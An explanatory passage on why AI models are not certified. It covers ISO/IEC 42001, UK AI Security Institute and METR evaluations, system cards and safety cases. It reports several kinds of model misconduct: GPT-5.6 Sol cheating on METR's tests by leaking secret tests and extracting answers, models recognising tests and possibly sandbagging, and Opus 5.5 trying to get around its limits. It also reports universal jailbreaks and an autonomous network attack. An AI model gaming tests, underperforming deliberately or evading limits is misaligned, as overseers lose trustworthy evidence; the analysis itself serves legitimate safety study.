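In January 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced that it had obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from Schellman, an American certifier accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board. Anthropic said in the announcement that its management system includes policies for responsible development, testing and monitoring, transparency measures, and assigned responsibility for oversight.

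The certificate records an outside body's judgement that Anthropic's management system meets ISO/IEC 42001 within the stated scope. That is more than Anthropic's own assurance, and the company can lose the certificate if it stops maintaining the system. Schellman issued the certificate before ISO/IEC 42006 was published, so the first audit couldn't have followed the final version.

Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers its management system, not any Claude model as a product. The standard doesn't limit how often a model may give dangerous instructions or define a capability level at which a company must stop a release. An auditor can check that Anthropic has a procedure for testing models and that managers act on the results, but doesn't decide whether the results are good enough. Anthropic can also release a new model without a new certificate, as long as the management system continues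 to pass its audits.

A buyer who wants to know more should read the certificate's scope and ask for the Statement of Applicability, because the certificate alone doesn't show which controls the company left out. Certifiers don't normally publish the audit report, which would list any nonconformities.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the Act's quality-management requirement

Article 17 of the Act also requires a management system, but only from providers of high-risk systems. The provider must have written procedures for design, testing, data management, risk management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate will already have some of these procedures and can reuse the records.

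An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't establish compliance with Article 17 of the EU AI Act. The Commission has not listed the standard as a harmonised standard under the Act, so meeting it gives no presumption of conformity. The standard also lets an organisation set its own objectives and decide how much risk to accept, although the organisation must consider the effects on other people. The Act requires providers to protect health, safety and fundamental rights whatever their business objectives are. CEN and CENELEC are drafting a separate standard, prEN 18286, to support compliance with Article 17.

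### What a process certificate is worth

The case for certifying management systems is strongest where products change quickly. A certificate for one version of a model could be out of date within weeks, but a rule that someone must test every version and approve the results still applies to the next one. ISO/IEC 42001 requires senior managers to assign responsibility, so investigators can find out after an accident who approved the release and what they knew. Regular audits also make it harder for a company to drop a safety review when a deadline approaches.

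Aviation's reliance on design assurance partly supports this argument. But a DO-178C review covers particular software with a particular function, and ISO/IEC 42001 has no equivalent of aviation's assurance levels. Two certified companies can accept very different levels of risk, as long as each follows its own procedures and meets the standard's general requirements.

Critics object that buyers will read the certificate as proof of a safe model. A hospital might ask suppliers whether their AI is certified, and a supplier could truthfully answer that it holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The hospital still wouldn't know whether the product works on its patients. The certificate could even reduce safety if a buyer accepted it in place of test results.

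ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids certified companies to use the certifier's mark on a product or in any way that suggests the product itself conforms. This rule is harder to apply to software than to physical packaging, because a company may describe its organisation and its models on the same web page.

The objection is a good reason not to rely on a process certificate alone, but the audit still has value. The Act's procedure for biometric systems combines the two kinds of evidence by requiring the notified body to approve the provider's quality-management system and also decide whether the product meets the requirements. If the stadium system fails the product assessment, the company can't sell it, even though its management system is well run.

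## Why the UK AI Security Institute and METR do not certify the models they test

Neither the EU AI Act nor ISO/IEC 42001 offers a certificate for a frontier model itself, so outside evidence about one comes mostly from evaluations. Two of the best-known evaluators are the UK's AI Security Institute, part of the government's science and technology department, and METR, a research non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete on their own. Both test models before release but do not certify them.

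### The Institute's position since 2024

The UK government launched the Institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. On 9 February 2024, in an early account of its methods, the AI Safety Institute (2024) wrote that its evaluations were not comprehensive safety assessments and that it did not aim to designate any system as "safe". It gave companies feedback but did not guarantee that the feedback was accurate, and the companies remained responsible for their release decisions. It described itself as a secondary check and not a regulator.

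Later that year, the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* added a scientific reason, calling the science "too nascent" for independent evaluations to serve as certification, meaning confident assurance that a particular system is safe. By 13 November 2024, the Institute had evaluated 16 models. That day, its director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, wrote in *Our First Year* that the tests were not "government safety certificates" and that the Institute never endorses a model's safety.

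This idea of certification is more demanding than ISO's, under which a system can meet the specified requirements without being safe. Somebody could already certify that a model refuses 99% of the requests on a fixed list, but a buyer would learn little from that, because attackers aren't limited to those requests. Most people would take a government certificate to mean that the model is safe, and the Institute declines to give that broader assurance.

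The AI Security Institute keeps to this position in its later publications, mostly through cautions about particular results. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of research on more than 30 systems. The report presents its results as a snapshot and doesn't name the models or compare their makers. In the UK government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, ministers added that the report was not an assessment of real-world AI risks today. In 2026, the Institute and its US counterpart called their joint assessment of the model Kimi K3 "preliminary". Daws (2026) reported in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* that in October the Institute published technical advice on gaps in the evaluation of frontier models.

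The Institute has become more willing to state what a model can do, but no more willing to state that a model is safe. In 2026, for example, it concluded that one model could attack weakly defended company networks by itself.

### How an evaluation runs

The Institute selects models that are likely to match or beat the best existing ones. It uses the computing power used in training as a rough guide, and admits that this can miss dangerous models. In 2024 it chose to test for chemical and biological misuse, cyberattacks, autonomous behaviour, effects on society and weak safeguards. For each risk, researchers try to map the path from an ability, such as writing a certain kind of code, to a real harm, such as an attack on a power grid. Their conclusions can cover only the paths they have mapped. Performance also varies so much between areas of cybersecurity that a poor score in one is weak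 evidence of poor ability in the others.

Researchers write down the methods, the scoring and the format of the results before they get access to the model. They can't choose the final prompts and tool settings in advance, because they have to adapt them to each model.

Testing usually starts with automated question sets. Another language model grades the answers against experts' marking schemes, and researchers check its grades against those of human experts. The chemistry and biology sets have more than 280 open-ended questions each. Experts with doctorates or similar experience scored 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology, and by 2025 the best models scored up to 60% higher. The Institute warns against making strong claims from these tests alone, because planning an experiment is different from answering exam questions.

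In agent tasks, researchers connect the model to tools through a "scaffold", software that lets it run commands, read the results and try again. In a typical cyber task, the model must break into a computer and find a hidden piece of text, which makes scoring easy. The result depends on the scaffold as well as the model. In late 2024, on a public set of software-engineering problems, the best outside scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40% compared with a basic one. A model may therefore fail an agent task because of the testers' scaffold.

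Experts then question the model, either following a planned scenario or pursuing an open goal such as "make a lot of money". They also attack its safeguards. The AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards for many kinds of harmful request, in every system it had tested. Of two systems released six months apart, one took ten minutes of expert work to jailbreak this way and the other took more than seven hours. A search that finds no jailbreak doesn't prove that none exists. Experts usually run each scenario only once, so they can't say how often it would succeed. A model that complies with a harmful request may also give wrong information, or information a novice can't use.

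Human studies measure whether people do better with the model than without it. In one, non-experts wrote laboratory protocols for recovering a virus. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as those who had only the internet (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 54% of the group with models would have. The study shows that the models help people write plans, but carrying out a plan in a laboratory takes other skills. Researchers can't ask volunteers to do anything harmful, so they must argue that a safer task is a good substitute. These studies are also too slow to run for every risk.

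To fit all this into the time before a release, the Institute devised three tiers of effort.

| Tier | Work | Time | What it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests in many areas | A few days of testing, or one to two weeks with checks and reporting | A quick sign of possible concern, with low confidence that the tests drew out the model's full ability |
| Standard | Manual work to draw out abilities, new attacks on safeguards, some expert testing | One to two weeks | Meaningful conclusions about a rise in ability |
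| Elevated | Full expert testing, sometimes with human studies | Several weeks | A deep assessment of one ability or safeguard |

A worrying or surprising result in one tier triggers the next, so an ability the light tests miss may never get a closer look. If light tests flag 80% of dangerous abilities and the later tiers confirm 95% of those, the whole process finds only 76%, and more thorough expert testing could raise that to at most 80%. In 2024 the Institute described the tiers as a work in progress and listed how well the light tests predict the results of the more thorough ones as an open question.

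### A 32-step attack, tested in April and May

Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports tests of the model on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network. An attacker must complete 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over, which the Institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Researchers gave the model network access and told it to attack. In each attempt it could use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

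Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. But nobody was defending the network, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The Institute concluded that the model could at least attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had got inside, but the Institute could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. Results were still improving at 100 million tokens, so a larger token budget would probably have raised the score.

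Ten attempts leave the success rate very uncertain. With three successes, the 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65%. Even so, three successes show that the model can do the task, and an attacker can try again. At 30% per attempt, five independent attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one success.

If the model had failed all ten attempts, the result would have shown much less. The upper bound on its success rate would still have been 26%, and only for that token budget and scaffold. The warehouse trials could reassure only if the maker's system performed well, whereas a test for a dangerous ability reassures when the model fails. A model can also fail because the testers did a poor job.

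In May, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the same model. The checkpoint completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower", a range built around industrial control equipment, in three of ten. The April version had got stuck on that range's ordinary computers before it reached the industrial equipment.

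The rise from three successes to six is weak evidence of improvement by itself. If the two versions were equally good and the nine successes fell at random among the twenty attempts, the newer version would get at least six of them 18% of the time. The result on "Cooling Tower" makes a real improvement more likely. The Institute sensibly concluded that its estimates can change meaningfully with later versions of the same model, even without a new release.

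A certificate would therefore have to name the checkpoint, not just "Claude Mythos Preview", and state the tools and token budget used in the tests. Somebody would also have to decide whether each new checkpoint needed another assessment, whereas the Institute only had to publish a second result.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR had difficulty with scoring in June 2026. It measures a model's 50% time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. On 26 June, METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was about to become OpenAI's leading model.

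Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

| Treatment of the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
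|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can make the estimated horizon too short, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most, so the upper end of that interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities.

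METR had a scoring rule before the test, as a certifier would, but still didn't trust the result. If a certification scheme had allowed release only when the whole confidence interval lay below 50 hours, Sol would have passed under METR's standard rule and failed under either alternative. A certifier bound by that scheme and using the standard rule would have had to issue the certificate, whereas METR was free to report that its test had stopped working.

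METR still judged that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models in software and research work. It did not believe that Sol could fully automate AI research or that it met the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's own safety framework. This comes closer to a certifier's decision than anything in the UK Institute's reports, because METR compared a model with a stated criterion. But METR's own measurement was too uncertain, so it based the judgement on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI.

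### Stated and inferred reasons for not certifying

The evaluators describe many limits on their work, but they link only some of them to their refusal to certify or guarantee anything.

| Limit | Who describes it | Is it their stated reason for not giving assurance? |
|---|---|---|
| Tests cover only some risks | The Institute | Yes |
| Tests may not draw out a model's full abilities | The Institute | Partly, as one of the open problems in a young science |
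| Models may recognise a test | The Institute and METR | No, this is an inference |
| Evaluators have limited access and time | The Institute and METR | METR cites OpenAI's control over confidential information; the rest is an inference |
| Nobody has agreed on thresholds | The Institute | No, this is an inference |
| The evaluator has no legal mandate | The Institute | No, this is an inference |

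The two best-supported reasons are that the tests are incomplete and that the science of evaluation is immature. In February 2024 the Institute wrote that evaluation had almost no established standards of best practice, and concluded that its own tests were therefore not comprehensive. Coverage can also shrink for practical reasons. In August 2026 the Institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people, and it paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. On 1 October it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its evaluation work. A model that arrived in September could therefore have had a less thorough cyber test than one that arrived in June.

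The AI Security Institute acknowledges that it may underestimate what models can do. A determined attacker might fine-tune a model (train it further for a particular task), build a special scaffold for it, and use a lot of computing power. The institute often lacks the means to fine-tune, and it doesn't always build a special scaffold or use as much computing power as it could.

Models can sometimes recognize that they are being tested, which is a newer problem and may be the hardest one for certification. The Institute's researchers found that models can deliberately underperform when told to. In more than 2,700 records of past tests, they found no model that had done so unprompted, although in a few cases a model recognized the test and acted differently. Their search relied on what the models wrote, so it could have missed deliberate underperformance that a model's written reasoning didn't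 reveal.

METR observed that Sol reasoned a good deal about how it was being evaluated. METR also found Sol's open misbehaviour partly reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed and reported it and so would probably notice something worse. METR might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, since that model could have learned to avoid detection. An ordinary certification scheme cannot work this way, because it has to count a better result in the product's favour. Estimating a product's safety from the number of clean trials also assumes that the product behaves the same way in use as in the test.

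OpenAI gave METR fairly generous access to Sol: the final version, a "railfree" version and the model's raw written reasoning. But METR wrote that an ordinary pre-release test can't establish whether a model is learning to evade the developer's monitoring, because this requires deep access to the company's internal systems. METR also worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its post. By METR's account, they checked only for confidential material, and METR didn't change its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR asks readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

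A certifier also needs thresholds agreed before testing, and the Institute wrote in 2024 that evaluators, governments and companies still needed a shared standard for which levels of ability are dangerous. METR could use OpenAI's threshold, but OpenAI set that threshold itself and can change it.

The lack of a legal mandate only partly explains why the Institute does not certify models. Ilott and Leung reported in 2024 that the government planned to give the Institute a statutory basis. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) said that it still had no power to compel companies to share models. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that the Institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest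 AI models, minister says* attributes this to a White House request to hold the models back until a US review. In October, the minister for AI announced that the Institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he didn't name them all.

The main reasons the Institute doesn't certify models are probably scientific. It doesn't know what to certify or how to test for it. An evaluator that depends on companies' goodwill also can't promise to test every important model, but private certifiers such as Schellman have no legal powers over companies either, and they can refuse a certificate if a company withholds records. The Institute could do the same if it solved the scientific problems.

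### The Ada Lovelace Institute's criticism

The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British research body, interviewed dozens of people who work on evaluations in companies, universities and civil society. *Safety first?*, which it published on 17 May 2024, argued that the government institute's approach was failing to give appropriate assurance that AI systems are safe.

It gave three main reasons. Developers can game the tests, for example by training a model on the questions. They can also change a model after the test, so the public may use a version that nobody outside the company has examined. Finally, safety depends on where and how people use a system. A drug regulator knows roughly who will take a medicine and at what dose, but someone testing a general-purpose model knows very little about the products other companies will build on it.

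The evaluators largely accept the first two points. The third is more fundamental, because better tests of the model would not resolve it. The assurance needed depends on the use, as with Daedalean's landing camera, so no test of a language model alone can show whether a hospital's chatbot is safe.

The Ada Lovelace Institute also objected that the government's testers could not block a release, and concluded that testing is meaningful only if an authority has the power to refuse approval. It wanted that power written into law, and it wanted the testers to work with each sector's regulators to test particular products.

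Partial evidence can still improve decisions. The UK government's *AI Security Institute* (2025), a factsheet on the Trends Report, states that the findings inform policy, strengthen safeguards and help companies make deployment decisions. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the testers with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities before release. A developer can block a jailbreak without knowing how many others remain, and a bank can improve its defences after reading about Mythos Preview even though nobody has measured the exact risk.

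This is a good answer to the claim that tests without approval powers are meaningless, but a weaker answer to doubts about whether they provide assurance. The government's factsheet names no release that a company delayed or changed because of a finding, and a company can still release a model after a bad result. The two sides also disagree less than their language suggests. The Ada Lovelace Institute accepted in 2024 that evaluations have some value for exploring what models can do. IT Pro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute* reports that a later study by the institute found evaluations useful but insufficient without other forms of governance.

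### When companies and journalists cite the results

A disclaimer works only if it reaches the people who hear about the test. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), dated 5 December, states that the US and UK institutes tested a version of o1 before release and that the card doesn't include those tests. The institutes' own report, published on 18 December, warned readers not to take the results as an indication of whether any system is "safe or appropriate for release" (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

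OpenAI's sentence was accurate and did not claim an endorsement. But for 13 days, readers of the card could read that two governments had examined the model but could not see the findings or the warning. In other cases, readers may never see the findings, because the UK institute keeps some results confidential. Readers can then be reassured that a model was tested even if the result was bad.

Companies also publish their own conclusions about safety, and readers can easily mistake these for the outside testers' conclusions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published 13 days after METR's post, claims that the company's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the associated risks", but METR's post contains no such finding.

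Journalists drew different lessons from the April test of Mythos Preview. Quinn, writing for the technology site Digit, considered it still unclear whether the model was a fundamental threat, since the testers couldn't tell whether it could attack well-defended systems. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* presented the same test as a warning. The testers' write-up supported both readings. But the uncertainty Quinn cited reflects a limit of the test, and a hurried reader may take it as a reason to worry less.

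Computer Weekly's headline about the Trends Report, *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, was also incomplete. It was accurate, since jailbreaks had become much harder to find in some systems, but it omitted that the testers had broken the safeguards of every system and that progress outside biological misuse had been much more limited.

News coverage better preserved METR's caution about Sol. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) put the scoring problem in its headline. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compared the test to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds for a barefoot person and over 3,000 pounds for the same person in boots. METR's summary gave all three figures together, so reporters who quoted one could see the others. Reporters are probably more likely to repeat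 a caution that is part of the result than one in a separate notice, though a handful of articles can't prove this.

Some of the government's own statements make it easier to imagine that the Institute has endorsed a model. Its factsheet describes the Institute's work as giving the public "visible proof" of the country's commitment to responsible AI, and the minister said in October 2026 that the tests help to keep people safe. Neither remark endorses a model, but more people will hear a minister than will read an appendix listing the tests' limitations.

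A disclaimer can tell careful readers what the evaluator has not promised, but it doesn't restrict how others use the result. Certifiers have more control because their rules restrict how a company may use the certification mark. Evaluators could ask for similar terms in their agreements with developers. For example, a company that mentions a test might have to link to the findings, name the version tested and repeat the main limitation.

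### A proposal for reproducible safety claims

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, May 2026) proposed setting standards for the safety claims themselves. NeurIPS is one of the main machine-learning conferences. The four Oxford researchers argue that the most consequential claims in AI safety are often the hardest for anyone else to check. Researchers who report a score on a standard image test usually share their code and data, while a developer that reports no dangerous ability in its model often publishes only a summary.

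They separate descriptive claims, such as "The model completed the attack in three of ten attempts", from normative claims that support a decision, such as "The model's cyber risk is below the threshold". Their rule covers any paper whose abstract, conclusion or policy discussion includes an argument that a model may be released, is above or below a threshold, or has adequate safeguards. It also covers any paper that reports tests for certain dangerous abilities, whatever the result, so that authors can't avoid the rule by careful wording.

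Such a paper would have to list each safety claim, its scope, the material needed to check it, and the uncertainties, such as a later change of checkpoint. It would then place each claim in one of three tiers.

- Public: the authors release the prompts, code, scoring rules and version details, and the claim gets full ordinary support.
- Controlled: the material is too dangerous to publish, so a confidential panel or approved auditors examine it, and the claim gets strong but qualified support.
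- Restricted: not even a confidential panel can see the material, so the authors may mention the claim as context but may not use it to argue that a model is below a threshold or ready for release.

The last rule, which Vishwarupe and colleagues call "right-scaling" the claim, is the most useful part of the proposal. Secrecy about a test for help with biological weapons may be fully justified, but outsiders still cannot check the result, so whoever reports it should claim less. Under this rule, METR could still present the three time horizons in its evaluation of Sol as descriptions, since it claims little for them. METR's judgement that Sol was below OpenAI's critical threshold would need a confidential review of the scores OpenAI supplied.

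Vishwarupe and colleagues use Mythos Preview as an example of how far current practice falls short. They chose it because they regard it as the most cooperative disclosure so far. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and outside bodies, including the UK AI Security Institute, ran their own tests. But Anthropic redacted important parts of the risk assessment, and outsiders couldn't reproduce the claims about safety.

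Reproducibility would not remove the other obstacles to certification. Another laboratory could rerun METR's tasks on Sol, get the same three horizons, and still not know which one to believe. The proposal would also apply only to papers submitted to NeurIPS, while most claims about the safety of new models first appear in system cards and evaluators' posts.

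## A developer's system card and the safety case a certifier would need

A system card is the report a developer publishes on a new model's abilities, risks and tests. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and published its *System Card* (2026) on 22 September 2026. In the card, Anthropic decides which side of a risk threshold the model falls on, a judgment the UK Institute avoids making. In ISO's terms, these are first-party conclusions, because Anthropic built the model, wrote the thresholds into its own Responsible Scaling Policy, and decided to release it.

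### Weapons and misalignment

The policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which Anthropic defined three weeks earlier in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the preceding model, Claude Mythos 5.1. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts whose scarcity holds back the development of new weapons. (Anthropic offers the same model to the general public, with more safeguards, as Claude Fable 5.1.)

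Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1, mainly because it had judged Mythos 5.1 to be at that level and found that Opus 5.5 differed from it only modestly. This conclusion doesn't need much evidence, because if it is wrong, Anthropic has added safeguards to a model that didn't need them.

An error about CB-2 would be far more dangerous. Anthropic concludes that Opus 5.5 has not reached this threshold, because it did not improve on several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below it. The CB-2 tests of Mythos 5.1 included designing RNA sequences and predicting whether altered virus shells would still package their genetic material. Anthropic held its judgement of that model "with some uncertainty", and its judgement of Opus 5.5 can't be much more certain because it depends on the comparison.

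The third conclusion concerns misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". Anthropic previously rated it "very low", but became less certain after the disclosure of incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations.

Anthropic refers readers to its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, for the reasoning behind this rating. Anthropic makes eight main claims there, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that its defences would probably stop some of the harm if such misalignment existed anyway. The report predates Opus 5.5, so a certifier would have to check each claim again for the new model.

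Anthropic's main alignment test is an automated audit that checks for bad behaviour in simulated situations. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, reports that the audit has roughly 2,000 scenarios and that Opus 5.5 did better than recent Claude models on nearly every measure. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that, in a separate evaluation, Opus 5.5 tried to get around its assigned limits about 85% less often than Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1. Anthropic described every attempt as low in severity and said the model had reported them all itself.

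These results show improvement, but they are hard to convert into a rate of catastrophic harm. If the audit had found no serious misbehaviour in 2,000 independent scenarios, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the rate of such misbehaviour at 0.15%, or 1,500 cases in a million tasks. Anthropic's scenarios are also not a random sample of real use. The true rate could be much lower if the scenarios are unusually provocative, or higher if the model recognises them as tests.

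### What outsiders checked and who decided

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names two outside evaluators, Frontier Design and METR. METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days and used five tasks. It asked whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 remains far from replacing its researchers and reports that outside testing was consistent with this.

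METR did not try to verify whether the model complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, and did not assess the model's alignment. Its work therefore does not directly support the conclusions about weapons or misalignment. METR worked under an unpaid agreement. It drafted its own summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text.

Anthropic itself decided to release Opus 5.5. For Mythos 5.1, the company wrote that outside evaluators' input contributes to its launch decisions, but it did not give them a veto. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi describes the internal process for a model released in February 2026. One team tested for specific capabilities, a second criticised the findings, the Responsible Scaling Officer received them, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had the final decision. Anthropic has since changed parts of its review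 process, so the steps for Opus 5.5 may have differed.

Help Net Security reports that Anthropic acknowledges current evaluations cannot identify every possible failure before release. Anthropic says in its announcement that it has extended its alignment tests to longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents, but that the testing "still has limits".

The card also reports some unflattering results. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra safeguards used in production, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. A certifier could not rely on the model's own refusals and would have to examine the safeguards around it.

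### Claim, argument, evidence and context

A safety case has four parts. The claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "The warehouse vehicle stops for people in its path." The evidence might be 300 trials without a failure. The argument is the reasoning that connects those trials to the claim, for instance that the test dummies moved and were dressed like real workers. The context is the set of conditions the claim covers, such as the vehicle's speed, the lighting and the software version.

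When a safety case states its argument separately from its evidence, a reviewer can reject the argument without disputing the data. For example, a reviewer can accept that a vehicle stopped for test dummies 300 times but reject the claim that it stops for pedestrians, because every dummy stood upright. Large cases divide the main claim into smaller ones, each with its own argument and evidence. Engineers often diagram these cases in Goal Structuring Notation, which places claims above references to the supporting data or results.

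Anthropic's conclusions about weapons could be written as a short safety case. Its main claim would be that releasing Opus 5.5 to the public with its biological safeguards on adds only a tolerable risk of a chemical or biological attack. The argument would treat known and new weapons separately. Anthropic assumes the model could help with known weapons, so there the claim depends on the safeguards working. For new weapons, it depends mainly on the limits of the model's abilities.

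| Part of the case | What Anthropic offers | What a certifier would have to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The released model, with the same biological safeguards as Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 | That this identifies one version of the model and one version of the safeguards |
| Risk threshold | CB-1 and CB-2, which are levels of ability | That staying below CB-2, and adding safeguards above CB-1, keeps the risk tolerable |
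| Claim about new weapons | Weaknesses that the model shares with Mythos 5.1 | That a model with these weaknesses would not give decisive help to a real weapons project |
| Claim about known weapons | Safeguards that block dangerous biological requests | That the safeguards hold against skilled and persistent people |
| Continued validity | New system cards and Risk Reports | That somebody will notice when the case no longer holds, and will act |

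**The risk threshold.** CB-1 and CB-2 describe what a model can do, whereas the main claim is about how much harm will follow. To connect them, let N be the number of people who seriously try to misuse the model in a year, q the chance that one of them gets past the safeguards, and h the increase in that person's chance of carrying out an attack. The expected number of extra attacks a year is

N × q × h

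With invented figures of 200 people, a 5% chance of getting past the safeguards, and an increase of one in 1,000, the result is 0.01 extra attacks a year, or one in a hundred years. If an attack killed 10,000 people, the model would cause an average of 100 deaths a year. Somebody would have to decide whether the model's benefits justify those deaths, and the people who might die have no say in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic can also change its own thresholds. Its August report lists an updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the previous report.

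A model that can't design RNA sequences well may still help a weapons project in other ways, such as finding mistakes in a plan. It also doesn't have to replace an expert completely, because a group that already has a mediocre expert might need only part of what a better one could provide. The certifier would therefore want biologists to explain which steps of a project the tests cover and why the model's failure at those steps would stop the project.

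When Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 with less safety training could run covert influence campaigns, the score fell in the range associated with one of the company's harm thresholds. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive, partly because the campaign had targeted simulated people. That caution was right, and a certifier should treat a reassuring biology test the same way if its link to real weapons is equally weak.

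**The reliability of the safeguards.** Developers often measure the share of harmful requests a safeguard blocks, but q is the chance that a person eventually succeeds. If a safeguard blocks 99% of harmful requests and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. One answer may be far too little to build a weapon, and Anthropic may notice the attempts and close the account. But an attacker who finds a general jailbreak can reuse it. The certifier would need results from people who had weeks to attack the whole system, including the account checks.

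Safeguards also change after release. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology. The change may have helped many legitimate researchers with little loss of safety. But "the same safeguards as Fable 5" could now mean those from its launch or the looser ones, so a certificate would have to specify which.

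**Conditions that void the claim.** The certifier should write these down before issuing anything, so that nobody has to argue about them after an incident. For this case they would include:

- a new version of the model, or a change that makes the safeguards block less
- a jailbreak that reliably produces dangerous biological answers
- a test with better tools in which the model overcomes one of the weaknesses the case depends on
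- theft of the model, because a thief could run it without the safeguards
- access for users outside the general public, such as biologists for whom Anthropic relaxes the safeguards after vetting them.

The last condition leaves open whether vetted access is safe. Showing that it is safe would require a separate safety case, with evidence about the vetting instead of the blocks.

The threshold is the weakest part of this case. More testing could improve the evidence on the model's weaknesses and the safeguards, but neither testing nor a certifier alone can settle how much added risk the public should bear. Aviation authorities set their target for catastrophic failures before a manufacturer presents its case.

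### The objections of safety engineers

Developers borrowed the safety case from industries such as nuclear power, where Britain formally introduced it in 1965. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) of the University of York review the safety cases that AI researchers have proposed for frontier models, and contend that they omit much of the original method. The researchers argue that the method's record in other industries is no longer a reason to use it for AI if the AI cases leave out the techniques that made it useful there.

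Their main criticism is that most of the proposed cases start too late. In these cases, researchers argue that a finished model is safe to release because tests have not found a serious problem. A safety engineer starts much earlier. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions made throughout its design, and firing birds into it is one check among many. For an AI model, the equivalent decisions include what to remove from the training data, which training methods to avoid because they make the model's reasoning harder to read, and how to monitor the model until the developer withdraws it.

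In the biology case, this would mean explaining why the model learned dangerous material. Anthropic might reply that it couldn't remove the material without making the model useless to medical researchers. A certifier could then ask what it had tried, a question that wouldn't come up if the safety case began with the finished model.

Feakins and colleagues also find claims presented with evidence but no argument connecting the two. For example, one published template lists test results under the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" without explaining how they support it. Readers can easily miss this gap in a long report because the test results may be excellent.

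Another gap is that some researchers consider only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or billions of dollars, which leaves unclear when a smaller fault becomes a hazard that somebody must control. Established industries also name a risk owner, a person or organisation that decides whether to accept the remaining risk. They have standards from which engineers can derive detailed requirements, such as ISO 26262 for car electronics. Frontier developers have few comparable standards and mostly set their own.

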